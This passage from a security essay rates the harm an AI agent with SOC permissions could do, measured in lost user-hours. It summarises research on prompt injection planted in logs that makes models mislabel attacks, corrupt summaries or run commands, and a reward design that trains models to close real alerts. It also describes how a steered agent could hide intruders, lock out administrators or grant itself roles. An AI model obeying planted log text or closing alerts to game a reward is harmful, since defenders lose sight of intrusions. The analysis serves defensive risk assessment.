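Some of the removed errors would also return if the SOC drew a new grid with reach on one side and time to restore on the other. One cell might cover "the whole company, for up to an hour." Isolating all 4,000 workstations would fall in that cell whether it lasted five minutes, which would lose about 333 hours of work, or the full hour, which would lose 4,000. Locking 100 people out for an eight-hour day would lose 800 hours and fall in a different cell. Whichever cell the SOC ranks higher, the ranking will be wrong for one of the two isolations.

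### Counting lost hours

The SOC can multiply the number of people affected by the hours each loses, because both are quantities. If 4,000 people are idle for an hour, they lose 4,000 user-hours, and that figure means the same thing in every row. When harm is a single number, every harm in a higher category is larger than any harm in a lower one.

The idea of estimating the impact of a defensive action comes from older research on software that responds to intrusions automatically. Toth and Kruegel complained that most such systems were inflexible because they used a fixed list that matched each kind of intrusion to a response. *A Pragmatic Approach to Intrusion Response Metrics* describes cost-sensitive selection, in which the software estimates the impact of the intrusion and of each possible response, then picks the response with the best trade-off.

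Debar (2015), in *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response*, presents an index of this kind, credited to Kheir and colleagues. Its core is

benefit = (impact of the intrusion if nobody responds − combined impact of intrusion and response) − cost of operating the response

The index then divides the benefit by the response's costs to give a percentage. Suppose a company would lose 3,000 user-hours to an intruder if it did nothing. The agent isolates 20 machines, the company loses 300 hours to the intrusion and the isolation together, and analysts spend 10 hours running the response. The benefit is 2,690 hours.

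That calculation assumes there is an intrusion to stop. When an attacker steers the agent into isolating healthy machines, the first term is zero and only the damage from the response remains. The matrix uses this research's method of estimating the damage from a response but leaves out the benefit, which belongs in the later decision about whether to grant the permission.

Measuring harm in user-hours favours availability over confidentiality and integrity, because an intruder who copies every mailbox may not interrupt anyone's work. *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response* reports the same bias in existing techniques for estimating the cost of a response. The SOC needs some way to measure harm that cannot be undone, however much time people spend on it.

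Money could cover both kinds of harm, since a fine for leaked data and a day of lost work both appear in the accounts. Krisper would go further and replace risk matrices with ranges, probability distributions and simulation. Most of these methods can't be applied here without a usable estimate of how often attackers will succeed, but ranges are still useful. A SOC can estimate user-hours from its own inventory and a timed test, but it would need the legal and finance teams to estimate harm in money.

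### The four levels

The company uses four levels of harm, based on how many people an action affects and how long it takes to restore them to their previous state. Each level has a boundary in user-hours.

| Level | Typical reach and time to restore | Lost user-hours | People permanently harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | Five people for a day | Under 100 | None |
| 2. Serious | 100 people for a day | 100 to 999 | 1 to 9 |
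| 3. Major | The whole company for an hour, or 100 people for two weeks | 1,000 to 9,999 | 10 to 99 |
| 4. Extreme | The whole company for two hours or more | 10,000 or more | 100 or more |

A working day counts as eight hours and a working week as 40. An outage lasts from the agent's action until people can work normally again, so it includes the time analysts need to notice the problem. The SOC counts every outage as though it began on a Monday morning, because an attacker can choose when to strike. Reach includes everyone who depends on the affected system.

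The last column is for harm that nobody can undo, such as the disclosure of private mail or the loss of records that exist nowhere else. The SOC counts each person harmed this way, including customers whose data leaks, as 100 lost user-hours. Work that people can redo doesn't belong in this column, because the SOC already counts the time they spend redoing it as lost hours. If killing a process destroys an hour of someone's unsaved typing, that counts as one lost hour, even though Zeltser classes the action as a delete.

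The 100-hour figure is a convention, and another company could reasonably choose a different one. At 50 hours a person, level 4 would begin at 200 people instead of 100. The choice matters least for the rows of greatest concern to the SOC. For example, an action that permanently harms all 5,000 account holders reaches level 4 at any rate of two hours a person or more. A payroll file or an administrator's mailbox may deserve a higher rate than ordinary mail, and the SOC can write that rate in the row.

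On this scale, isolating every workstation for an hour would lose 4,000 user-hours and rate level 3. If rebuilding wiped workstations took five working days, wiping them all would lose 160,000 user-hours and rate level 4. The two harms get different levels here, although both rated "high" under the federal definitions. A mass isolation that lasted a full day would lose 32,000 user-hours and also rate level 4, so the SOC writes the estimate next to the level and uses the estimate whenever it compares two rows.

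Each boundary is ten times the one below it because the estimates are rough. A SOC may not know whether recovery would take three hours or six, but it can usually tell three hours from thirty. The top boundary is two hours of work for each of the 5,000 account holders, so a company with 500 accounts would divide all three boundaries by ten. An even number of levels also helps, since Krisper notes that an odd number gives raters a neutral middle and that people tend to avoid the ends of a scale.

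To limit the jump at the boundaries between levels, the SOC enters a low and a high estimate and uses the level of the high one. If analysts think reconnecting all 4,000 workstations would take one to three hours, the range is 4,000 to 12,000 user-hours, and the row gets level 4. They can lower it to level 3 by timing themselves on a test group and showing that all 4,000 would take less than two and a half hours.

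## Rating harm to confidentiality and integrity

The company can now fill in the first two columns of its matrix. It makes these first ratings without counting the SOC's own safeguards, and it follows two conventions.

The company assumes an attacker can get anything the agent can read. The agent writes tickets, answers questions in a chat window and looks up suspicious addresses on outside services, and any of these can leak data. A SOC that has blocked every such route, and tested that the blocks work, can lower the second rating.

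Some actions help an intruder stay hidden or get back in. The company counts the resulting damage only once, under the kind of harm that came first. If the agent wrongly closes an alert and the intruder then steals mail, the whole loss counts under integrity, because the wrongly closed alert came first. If the company counted the loss under every kind of harm, one closed alert would get the same high rating in every column.

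### What an agent can give away by reading

Teams tend to grant read permissions first because reading changes nothing. Patel similarly recommends letting the agent read, reason and recommend, while a person approves any action. That approval step would not have stopped the payroll searches in his own example, which were only reads. His other advice, to give the agent access to only specific log indexes (sections of the log store) and case queues, might have stopped them.

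Logs contain private information as well as signs of attack. Sign-in records show when and where each employee works, and web logs show who visits job sites or reads about an illness. Passwords get into logs by accident, for example when somebody types one into the username box or an administrator includes one in a command that the EDR records. A log search covers all 5,000 account holders, and permanent harm to 100 people is enough for level 4, so permission 2 gets a 4 for confidentiality. Permission 3 gets a 4 for the same reason. According to Appel, a single Exchange role, full_access_as_app, opens every mailbox in the tenant.

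An intruder with permission 1 can read the alert queue, see which stolen machines the SOC has found, and move to one it hasn't. The SOC's detection still works and its analysts are on shift day and night, so the company assumes they will find the intruder again within a working day. If the intruder puts a department of 500 people out of action for that day, the company loses 4,000 user-hours, which is level 3. Permission 4 gets the same confidentiality rating, because an agent that edits alerts has to be able to read them.

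Searching may require more than a read permission. CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* lists both a read scope and a write scope for running searches in CrowdStrike's SIEM through its server for AI agents. A SOC using that product would have to find out what else the write scope allows before rating the integrity harm as minor. The invented company has checked that its own SIEM credential can only search, so permissions 1 and 2 both get a 1 for integrity.

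In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether text planted in logs can leak information through the model that reads them. They gave three production models a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which were hostile. Besides leaking information, the attackers aimed to hide their activity, raise false alarms and take over the model's output.

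The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average across the models. That figure covers all four goals, so it doesn't show how often data leaked. A benchmark is also weaker evidence than an incident. Spreading the hostile text over several log entries, which defeats filters that check one entry at a time, worked in 76.4% of cases. Combining filtering, firmer instructions and output checks reduced the vulnerability to 8.4% of its original level.

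Workplace coding assistants have a similar weakness. SC Media reports that researchers used error logs to steer these assistants, an attack they call GhostJacking. Their company, Tenet, released a free tool that stops the assistant from reading credentials and blocks its outbound network access by default. With that access blocked, an assistant that has read a password can do far less harm because it can't send the password out.

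### Hiding an intruder from the defenders

The company rates closing an alert by the damage that a response to the alert would have prevented. Closing it changes one field in a database, and an analyst can reopen it with a click, so that change alone would be a level 1 harm.

Permission 4 gets a 4 for integrity, even though the intruder causes the damage and not the agent. The SOC uses alerts to prevent this damage, and whoever steers an agent with permission 4 can close every alert in the queue. If the intruder went on to ruin all 4,000 workstations, rebuilding them would take the 160,000 user-hours that the SOC estimated for a mass wipe.

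This kind of harm can also go unnoticed for much longer than an outage. When an agent isolates the wrong machines, their users call the help desk within minutes, but nobody calls about a wrongly closed alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. Downgrading an alert can hide it almost as well as closing it, since a busy SOC may never reach alerts marked "low".

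An exclusion is worse than closing an alert in two respects. It prevents the EDR from detecting the activity, so there may be no alert to reopen, and it stays in place after the SOC has discovered the manipulation and switched off the agent's credential. Permission 7 gets a 4 for integrity.

Vendors differ in how easily a SOC can withhold permission to set exclusions. CrowdStrike has separate scopes for behavioural exclusions, machine-learning exclusions and folders its sensor should ignore, each with read and write versions. In Microsoft's roles for people, a single permission called "Manage security settings in Security Center" covers alert suppression, folder exclusions for automation, lists of allowed and blocked items, and removing devices from Defender, according to *Create and manage roles for role-based access control*. In the Australian Signals Directorate's published baseline configuration,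 staff who fix infected machines can investigate alerts and run advanced remote commands but don't have this permission. Withholding it from an agent would be no stricter than the baseline already is with those staff.

Permission 8, blocking addresses and files, has a similar problem because it may also include the right to allow them. A post on Microsoft Tech Community lists managing both the allowed and blocked lists among the rights that Defender groups under response actions. Someone with that right could allow the attacker's file or server, which has much the same effect as an exclusion. The company rates permission 8 a 4 until it can show that its agent's credential can only add blocks.

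Deleting mail can destroy evidence. A phishing message shows its sender, attachments and recipients, so if the agent purges every copy before an analyst has saved one, the SOC may not be able to tell who else opened it. The agent could also delete an employee's report of a strange sign-in request, or a bank's question about changed payment details. These deletions would be hard to spot because their log entries would look like those of the agent's routine purges. The company hasn't yet tested whether the mail system's API can permanently erase a message, so permission 3 gets a 4 for integrity as well.

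Releasing an isolated device gives the intruder access to it again, often while analysts believe they have dealt with the intrusion. Draghia gives the tools for isolating and releasing devices to the same sub-agent. This makes sense because an agent that isolates a device by mistake should be able to reconnect it. But he keeps both tools away from his triage agent, which reads the alerts.

Releasing a machine from isolation does less damage than adding an exclusion because the EDR still reports what happens on the machine, and analysts can isolate it again. The company uses the same estimate as for a leaked alert queue, 4,000 user-hours, so permission 5 gets a 3 for integrity. A SOC with nobody on shift at night should enter a 4, because an intruder who releases machines at 7 p.m. could have twelve hours to spread from them.

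### How often language models misjudge alerts

An agent can close a true alert even when no one has manipulated it. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Agents organised in five common ways, from a single quick pass to repeated searching with self-checks, could search the surrounding logs and had to dismiss or escalate each alert. The best approach missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

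The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened. When their searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own decision mostly introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

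Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent analysts about 230 of the 1,247 total alerts (18.4%). Its design was guided by earlier failures on these same alerts, so it may do less well elsewhere. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the results mostly concern noisy scanning and are weak evidence about quieter intruders.

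Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested the effect of manipulation. For each test condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and inserted hostile text into one field of each malicious entry. They tried four kinds of text against OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, with no defence and with three defences, and had the model label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. With no defence, the most effective kind of text got the model to label 68% of the malicious entries as benign. The three defences reduced this to between 15% and 33%, and the most elaborate was the least effective.

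The summaries were easier to corrupt. One kind of text misled 96% of them without defences and 38% under the strictest output rules. Most of the misled summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling the entry benign, so a check that looked only for a false "benign" label would have missed nearly all of them. Even if a SOC withholds permission 4, an analyst who reads only the misleading summary may close the alert.

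The best-known kind of manipulation never worked on the labels, so a SOC that tested only that kind would wrongly conclude that its agent was safe. Pandey and Bhujang used one fairly old, small model and artificial logs, and results from other set-ups vary widely. In Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, for example, manipulation of a simulated SOC summariser succeeded in 16.1% of runs (362 of 2,250) on five open-source models.

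Newer models still make these mistakes. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company of 200 people with 35 log sources and had Google's Gemini models triage the alerts. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, 12 to 17 had no open alert afterward. Canale counts an attack as lost only when that happens. This is a better measure for a SOC than the share of alerts wrongly closed, because one attack often raises several alerts.

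Canale also simulated an attacker who sees only whether the alert closed and can try again with different text. The smaller model, flash-lite, closed 19 of 46 cases before the attacker had changed anything. The attacker got it to close 22% of the remaining cases at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 did much better, closing 4 of 28 cases before any attack and 17% of the rest under attack, with no further closures over four attempts. A fixed rule that let the model close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was below 0.9 reduced the attacker's success to 30% against flash-lite and 8% against Gemini 4.

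Canale recommends sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model. Those alerts covered 102 of the 127 attacks the system detected, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, though it lost four attacks in three later simulations. The simulated company faces far more attacks than a real one would, and Canale is its only author, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the difference between letting a model close any alert and letting it close only some.

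Training can also make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale rewarded a small model with 1 point for closing a false alarm and took 1 point away for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the average rewards are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst: 0.5p

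Closing an alert earns a higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4, so a model that estimated a 30% chance of an attack would do best to close it. After this training, the model closed between 43% and 86% of the attack alerts of types it had not seen before, up from 36%. Canale thinks the incentive is a likely explanation, but his experiments can't confirm it. A SOC could still ask a vendor how training scored the model for sending an analyst a false alarm.

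These error rates matter more for permission 4 than for isolating devices, where somebody loses a few hours if the agent makes an honest mistake. If the agent wrongly closes an alert that was the only sign of a serious intrusion, the mistake can do as much harm as closing it deliberately.

### Commands whose harm has no fixed limit

The SOC can't write down a worst case in advance for permission 6, running commands on devices, because a command can do whatever the device and the people signed in to it can do. On a receptionist's laptop, that means reading her files, taking the passwords saved in her browser and changing documents in the shared folders she can open. On a domain controller, it could mean changing every account in the company. *Abuse and Detection of M365D Live Response for privilege escalation* covers the use of live response, Defender's remote command feature, to gain control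 of an organisation's most privileged machines. The company rates permission 6 at 4 for both harms and writes "no fixed limit" instead of an estimate.

Some models run commands that they find in logs. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as assistants that read cloud logs and fix problems, with 160 attack runs per model in each condition. When the assistants had permission to act, the share of runs in which they ran the planted command word for word ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Telling them not to carry out fixes brought most models down to 0%, but the Llama model still ran the command in 30% of runs. How well such an instruction protects a SOC therefore depends on the model it uses.

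Vendors offer some separation between reading and acting, but it works better for people than for agents. For people, Microsoft divides live response into basic and advanced commands. Basic commands let an analyst list running programs, view network connections and search for files. Advanced commands include running a script, placing a file on the device, removing a threat and, on Macs, isolating and releasing the machine. But the basic list has `getfile`, which downloads files of up to 3 GB. In an older copy of Microsoft's page on roles, basic commands exclude file copies and downloads fall under the advanced rights, so a SOC should test its own roles before relying on the distinction.

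An agent that uses Defender's API doesn't get this division. Axonius' *Microsoft Defender ATP*, a guide to connecting another product to Defender, lists one permission, Machine.LiveResponse, for both running scripts and collecting files. But the scripts have to come from a library in Defender, and documentation from Akto, a security vendor, lists a separate permission, Library.Manage, for uploading them.

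Withholding Library.Manage limits the agent to scripts that somebody has already approved, but the agent can pass arguments to them, so a script that runs whatever command it receives would remove that limit. The SOC should read through the library for such scripts before relying on the restriction. It also shouldn't rely on being able to stop a command partway, because Microsoft warns that cancelling one in the portal doesn't stop it on the device.

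The remote commands in CrowdStrike's server for AI agents are all read-only, but its credential needs both read and write scopes for remote response. As with the tag tool, the credential may allow more than the tools do. CrowdStrike's *Real Time Response Admin* describes a separate part of the API for administrator commands, including a call that sends one command to a batch of devices.

Even perfectly separating read from write permissions would lower only the integrity rating, to 1. An agent limited to reading could still copy files from every workstation, so its confidentiality rating would stay at 4.

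### The remaining permissions and the table

Enabling an account (permission 9) can give a stolen account back to the intruder. For ordinary accounts, the company would rate this 3, the same as releasing a device. But the SOC doesn't know whether the permission covers the 12 administrators' accounts. An intruder who regained one of those could switch off detection, so the row stays at 4 until somebody runs the test.

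Someone who uses permission 10 to set a new password can read and delete what the account holds. A hundred accounts would be enough for level 4 for both confidentiality and integrity. A second sign-in step, such as a code on the employee's phone, might prevent this, and the company will count it in the second rating if it works in a test.

Wiping a device (permission 11) reveals no information, but it destroys files that exist nowhere else, which NIST counts as a harm to integrity. Across 4,000 workstations, at least 100 people probably have files they couldn't replace. A wipe also removes any traces an intruder left on the machine.

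The company rates permission 12 by the more powerful of its two parts, assigning roles. Appel notes that a related Graph permission, AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, allows an app to grant any application permission without the usual consent. An agent with that permission could give itself all the other permissions in the table.

Nine permissions are rated level 4 for integrity, so the SOC can't use the level alone to decide which to deal with first. It therefore also records how long each harm might go unnoticed. Users would report a mass wipe within minutes, and analysts should notice a released device within a day. A wrongly closed alert could stay hidden until the intruder sets off another one. A malicious exclusion could last three months, because that is how often the company reviews its exclusions, so the SOC moves permission 7 to the top of its list.

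| | Permission | Confidentiality | Integrity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read alerts and device inventory | 3 | 1 | Shows an intruder which machines the SOC has found |
| 2 | Search all logs | 4 | 1 | Exposes personal data and stray passwords of 5,000 people |
| 3 | Search and purge mail | 4 | 4 | Opens every mailbox and can delete evidence |
| 4 | Close or edit alerts | 3 | 4 | Can hide every detection from analysts |
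| 5 | Isolate and release devices | 1 | 3 | Can give a machine back to the intruder, though the EDR still watches it |
| 6 | Run commands on devices | 4 | 4 | No fixed limit: does whatever the device and its users can do |
| 7 | Add detection exclusions | 1 | 4 | Prevents alerts about malware until somebody reviews the list |
| 8 | Block addresses, domains or files | 1 | 4 | May also allow an attacker's file or server |
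| 9 | Disable and enable accounts | 1 | 4 | May give an intruder back a stolen administrator account |
| 10 | Revoke sessions and reset passwords | 4 | 4 | Lets whoever sets the password act as that person |
| 11 | Wipe devices | 1 | 4 | Destroys evidence and files that exist nowhere else |
| 12 | Assign roles or add credentials to applications | 4 | 4 | Can grant the agent any other permission |

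## Rating harm to availability, including outages caused by the defenders

The third column of the matrix covers lost service, including self-inflicted outages, in which the defenders' own response takes a service down.

The company can estimate the harm from outages more directly than the harm from leaks, because it can count its machines and time the repairs. It still leaves its own safeguards out of the first rating.

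### Estimating a mass isolation

The estimate takes two steps:

targets hit = calls per minute × targets per call × minutes until someone stops the agent (up to the number of targets that exist)

lost user-hours = targets hit × user-hours lost per target each hour × hours until it works again

Microsoft allows 100 isolation calls a minute, and each call isolates one device. If the agent calls at that rate and the SOC needs 10 minutes to stop it, 1,000 devices will be cut off. The company assumes that nobody can work on an isolated workstation, so each one means a lost user-hour for every hour it stays isolated.

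The last factor depends on how analysts release the devices. If an analyst needs 2 minutes to find a device in the Defender portal, release it and check that it is back, releasing 1,000 devices takes about 33 hours of staff time. Five analysts could finish in 6 hours and 40 minutes. Devices would come back steadily over that period, so the average wait would be 3 hours and 20 minutes. Each device is also offline for about five minutes, on average, before the agent stops. The total is about 3,400 user-hours, which is level 3.

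The number of hours lost grows faster than the number of devices isolated. With the same five analysts, isolating twice as many devices would also double the average wait, so the company would lose four times as many hours.

A script could release devices much faster. If Microsoft allows as many release calls a minute as isolation calls, releasing 1,000 devices would take 10 minutes. If the script released them in the order the agent isolated them, each would be offline for about 10 minutes, a loss of about 170 user-hours, or level 2. The script would have to skip the machines that analysts had isolated on purpose. The company hasn't written such a script, so it relies on releasing devices by hand.

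Some devices go offline only after the SOC has stopped the agent. Red Canary's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail* explains that if a device is switched off, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for three days. A laptop that was off on Monday can therefore lose its connection on Tuesday. Some other EDR products keep trying indefinitely, so an employee could return from a month's leave and have their computer isolated. Analysts have to look for pending isolation requests as well as devices that are already isolated.

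An attacker could start with the six domain controllers, which most of the company's 5,000 account holders need to sign in. Isolating them takes six calls, which the agent could send in under four seconds, so the rate limit gives no protection. If analysts find the cause and release the servers within an hour, the company loses up to 5,000 user-hours. If someone has to go to the machines and the outage lasts three hours, it loses 15,000, which is level 4.

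This estimate assumes that the call works on domain controllers, and the SOC should test this on a spare server. Microsoft's list of systems that the call can fully isolate includes Windows 10, Windows 11 and Linux, but not Windows Server. If the call fails on the domain controllers, the workstations will determine the rating.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

The 10 minutes the company allows for stopping the agent is a guess. Two outages in 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, give an idea of how long staff can take to trace an outage to its cause. Both affected R2, Cloudflare's file storage service.

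The first outage began on 6 February with a routine report of a phishing site hosted on R2 (Cloudflare, 2025). The person handling the report meant to take down that site but disabled the R2 Gateway, the service that handles every request to R2. All requests to R2 failed for 59 minutes, and so did uploads to Cloudflare's video and image services, which depend on R2. Cloudflare already had checks to keep staff from accidentally blocking its own web addresses, but nothing stopped them from disabling a product on one of its own accounts.

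The invented company wants permission 8 for something close to taking down phishing sites. The Cloudflare employee had a legitimate reason to act but chose the wrong target, and an agent could make the same mistake without being manipulated.

Jones (2025) explains the second outage in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*. Engineers were replacing the credentials that the gateway uses to reach R2's storage. They left one option out of a command, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the gateway. They then deleted the old credentials, which the production gateway was still using. For 67 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed.

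| Stage | 6 February | 21 March |
|---|---|---|
| Service starts failing to first alert | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| First alert to finding the cause | 25 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Finding the cause to full recovery | 31 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total | 59 minutes | 67 minutes |

Cloudflare's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong, but they took much longer to find the cause. A SOC would have the same difficulty, since nobody stops an agent until they suspect it. If the company needed 30 minutes to identify the agent as the cause, the agent would reach Microsoft's hourly limit of 1,500 devices. Releasing them by hand would take 50 hours of staff time, and users would lose about 8,100 hours in total. This is more than twice the first estimate, but still level 3. The company might find the cause faster than Cloudflare did, because Defender records every isolation and an analyst who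 checked that record would see the agent's name on all of them.

The March outage was harder to diagnose because its effects were delayed. The engineers deleted the old credentials at 20:37, but the deletion took time to spread through the storage systems, and R2 didn't begin to fail until 21:38. Because the decline was gradual, they suspected that the new credentials weren't spreading properly, so they created another set and deployed it with the same option missing. An agent that can change an application's secret, as permission 12a allows, could cause a similar outage, with an hour or more between the change and the first complaint.

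An outage doesn't always stop all work. In the March outage, most reads succeeded because Cloudflare keeps copies of popular files in a cache in front of the storage. A company with good evidence that people could do half their work offline could count each hour a user is affected as half a user-hour. Without such evidence, the invented company counts the full hour.

Outages can also destroy information that a SOC needs. Nobody lost files stored on R2 in February, but the service that sends Cloudflare's customers their logs ran out of space to hold them while R2 was down, and some delivery jobs lost up to 13.6% of their logs. In March the logs arrived up to 70 minutes late, but complete. A SOC whose log storage goes down could be missing logs from the period it most needs to investigate.

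### Disabling accounts

The company hasn't found a rate limit for permission 9, so it borrows the figure of 100 calls a minute. At that rate, the agent could disable 1,000 accounts in 10 minutes. Re-enabling them by hand at 2 minutes each would take 33 hours of staff time, the same as releasing devices, but here the 12 administrators would do the work and finish in under three hours. The company would lose about 1,500 user-hours, which is level 3.

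Ten minutes may be optimistic for accounts too. Disabling an account stops new sign-ins, but an application may keep accepting an earlier token until it expires, often after about an hour. If nobody complains until then, the agent has time to disable all 5,000 accounts, which takes 50 minutes. Re-enabling them by hand would take the 12 administrators 14 hours. The average user would wait about seven hours, so the total loss would be about 35,000 user-hours, or level 4.

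A script could re-enable everyone in under an hour, but it needs a list of the accounts the agent disabled. Enabling every disabled account would also restore access to former employees' accounts and any stolen accounts the SOC had locked.

Disabling one account can also affect far more than one person. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* describes a hypothetical agent that sees suspicious activity on an administrator's account, disables it, revokes its sessions and quarantines two computers. The account turns out to belong to a program that connects two revenue-generating systems, so the response causes an outage. For accounts like this, the SOC has to count the people who depend on the program instead of assuming one user per account. The company's list of user accounts doesn't include that number, so the SOC may have to ask the teams that run each program.

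### When the action removes the means of undoing it

All of these estimates assume that somebody can still sign in and reverse the action. Cloudflare's engineers found in February that this isn't always possible. Four minutes after finding the cause, they tried to turn the gateway back on with an internal administration tool, but the tool relied on R2. They had to find an operations team with lower-level access. R2 recovered 27 minutes after the failed attempt, and nearly half of the outage came after the engineers knew what to do.

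An attacker would aim for this situation. If permission 9 covers the company's 12 administrators, the agent could lock them all out in about seven seconds. Nobody could then switch off the agent's credential in Entra, because that also takes an administrator, so the agent could go on locking out the remaining accounts. The SOC could shut down the agent's software, but that would help only if the attacker hadn't copied its token.

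Recovery would depend on the emergency administrator account. Suppose someone takes half a day to find the password, sign in and confirm what happened. That person then restores the 12 administrators, who re-enable everyone else by hand. The average user would be locked out for about 11 hours, and the company would lose about 55,000 user-hours. This estimate assumes the agent couldn't disable the emergency account too, which the SOC would have to test.

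Isolating the domain controllers can have a similar effect. An isolated device normally stays in contact with Defender's cloud service, so a release command should reach it, but the analysts may be unable to send one. Some companies' cloud sign-in checks passwords with their own domain controllers, so isolating them could lock analysts out of the portal they need to release the controllers. The agent could also isolate the analysts' workstations first.

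Permission 8 needs even less time, because a single rule can apply to every computer. If the agent blocked the address of the company's sign-in page, nobody could sign in from a workstation. To remove the rule, an administrator would have to sign in from a device that the rule doesn't cover, such as a personal phone, which the company's security policy may reject. The company allows half an hour to find the cause, two hours to get one administrator signed in and half an hour for the workstations to receive the change. With 4,000 workstations out of use for three hours, it loses 12,000 user-hours, which is level 4.

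To find these cases in other rows, the SOC can list the account, device, network connection and working tool a person would need to reverse the action, then check whether the permission could affect any of them. If it could, the estimate should use the time the fallback takes, preferably measured in a drill.

### Mass lockouts in Microsoft Entra

In April 2025, Microsoft's own protective measures locked people out of their accounts. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes being unable to sign in to Teams on a Saturday morning. His audit log showed that a Microsoft application called MACE Credential Revocation had cancelled his account's existing sign-ins at 05:01 UTC. Entra had also marked his credentials as leaked and blocked the account as a risk.

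Microsoft's support staff told customers that the company had discovered it was storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, when it should have stored only information about the tokens. It cancelled those tokens to protect the users, which "inadvertently generated alerts" that their credentials might have been stolen. Microsoft said it had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

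The cause is fairly clear, but some details aren't. Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April, but the problem appears in the administrator's log on Saturday. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that several administrators saw the application install itself in their tenants shortly before the lockouts.

The total number of accounts is also uncertain. The administrator who wrote the first-hand report had only one blocked account in his tenant. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports lockouts at various organisations and mentions one person with around half a dozen blocked accounts. The "mass lockout" seems to have affected a few accounts at each of many organisations, so it is weak evidence for what happens when a whole company loses access at once.

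The Entra lockouts illustrate how one protective step can set off others. Microsoft cancelled some tokens, which raised false alerts, and the alerts led Entra to block the accounts. A SOC agent that received those alerts would have had no obvious reason to doubt them, since they came from the identity platform. One administrator fixed his account by resetting his own password. If an agent with permission 9 had responded to the alert by disabling the account, he would have needed another administrator to restore it.

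The rating for permission 10, revoking sessions and resetting passwords, depends on how many people can reset their own passwords. Suppose an attacker has the agent change all 5,000 passwords. If everyone could set a new one in 10 minutes, the company would lose about 830 user-hours, which is level 2. But some people won't have registered the phone number or app that a self-service reset requires. If that is one person in five, 1,000 people will need the help desk. With 10 staff taking 10 minutes per call, those 1,000 people will wait more than eight working hours on average, and the total loss across all 5,000 people will be about 9,000 user-hours. If everyone also loses half an hour before the company understands the problem, the total is 11,500, which is level 4.

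Most of that loss comes from the 1,000 people who can't reset their own passwords. If only one person in 20 needed the help desk, the total would fall to about 3,800 user-hours, or level 3. The company can therefore lower this rating by getting people to register, without changing the agent.

### The attack on Stryker

Damage from wiping devices takes much longer to repair. On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. A week later, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack in urging organisations to secure their endpoint management systems, the software that IT staff use to configure and wipe computers remotely. It warned of similar attacks that misuse legitimate management software. Its recommendations included requiring a second administrator's approval before a wipe.

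TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* repeats a more detailed version that an unnamed source gave to the news site BleepingComputer. According to that source, the attackers took over an administrator account for Intune, the Microsoft service that permission 11 would use. They then used that account to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra.

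Accounts of the damage differ. The attackers, a group called Handala, claimed they wiped more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, and had an obvious reason to exaggerate. TechRadar reported "tens of thousands" in its headline, and Cybersecurity Dive reported "thousands of company devices". Even the lowest figure would be more than enough for level 4 at the invented company. If each rebuild takes five working days, each wipe means 40 lost user-hours, so 250 wipes reach level 4. An agent sending 25 wipe commands a minute would do that in 10 minutes.

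Early reports and Stryker itself said the attackers used no malware. Stryker corrected this on 23 March in its *Customer Updates* (2026), after investigators found a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity. So the attack was probably more than a misuse of Stryker's own tools, although the file couldn't spread by itself.

The best evidence for the effect on the business is Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. Stryker judged the effect on its operations material. Manufacturing and supply-chain costs took two percentage points off its gross margin, mainly because production stood idle. On sales of $6.02 billion, that comes to about $120 million. Adjusted earnings per share, which leave out one-off costs, fell 8.5%. Net earnings rose, but the previous year included large one-off charges.

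Stryker's sales grew by 2.6%. Healthcare Dive reports that they had grown by 10% to nearly 12% in every quarter of the previous year, and that Stryker declined to say how much the attack had cost it in sales. Other factors also affected growth, so the attack can't account for the whole gap.

Stryker's statements about the outage's length are harder to reconcile. Stryker says in the filing that it resumed manufacturing "shortly after" the attack, but MarketBeat (2026) quotes its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, telling investors that the company "couldn't make product for almost three weeks". Both could be true if some plants restarted much earlier than others. In its update of 23 March, 12 days after the attack, Stryker said it was still bringing critical production lines back.

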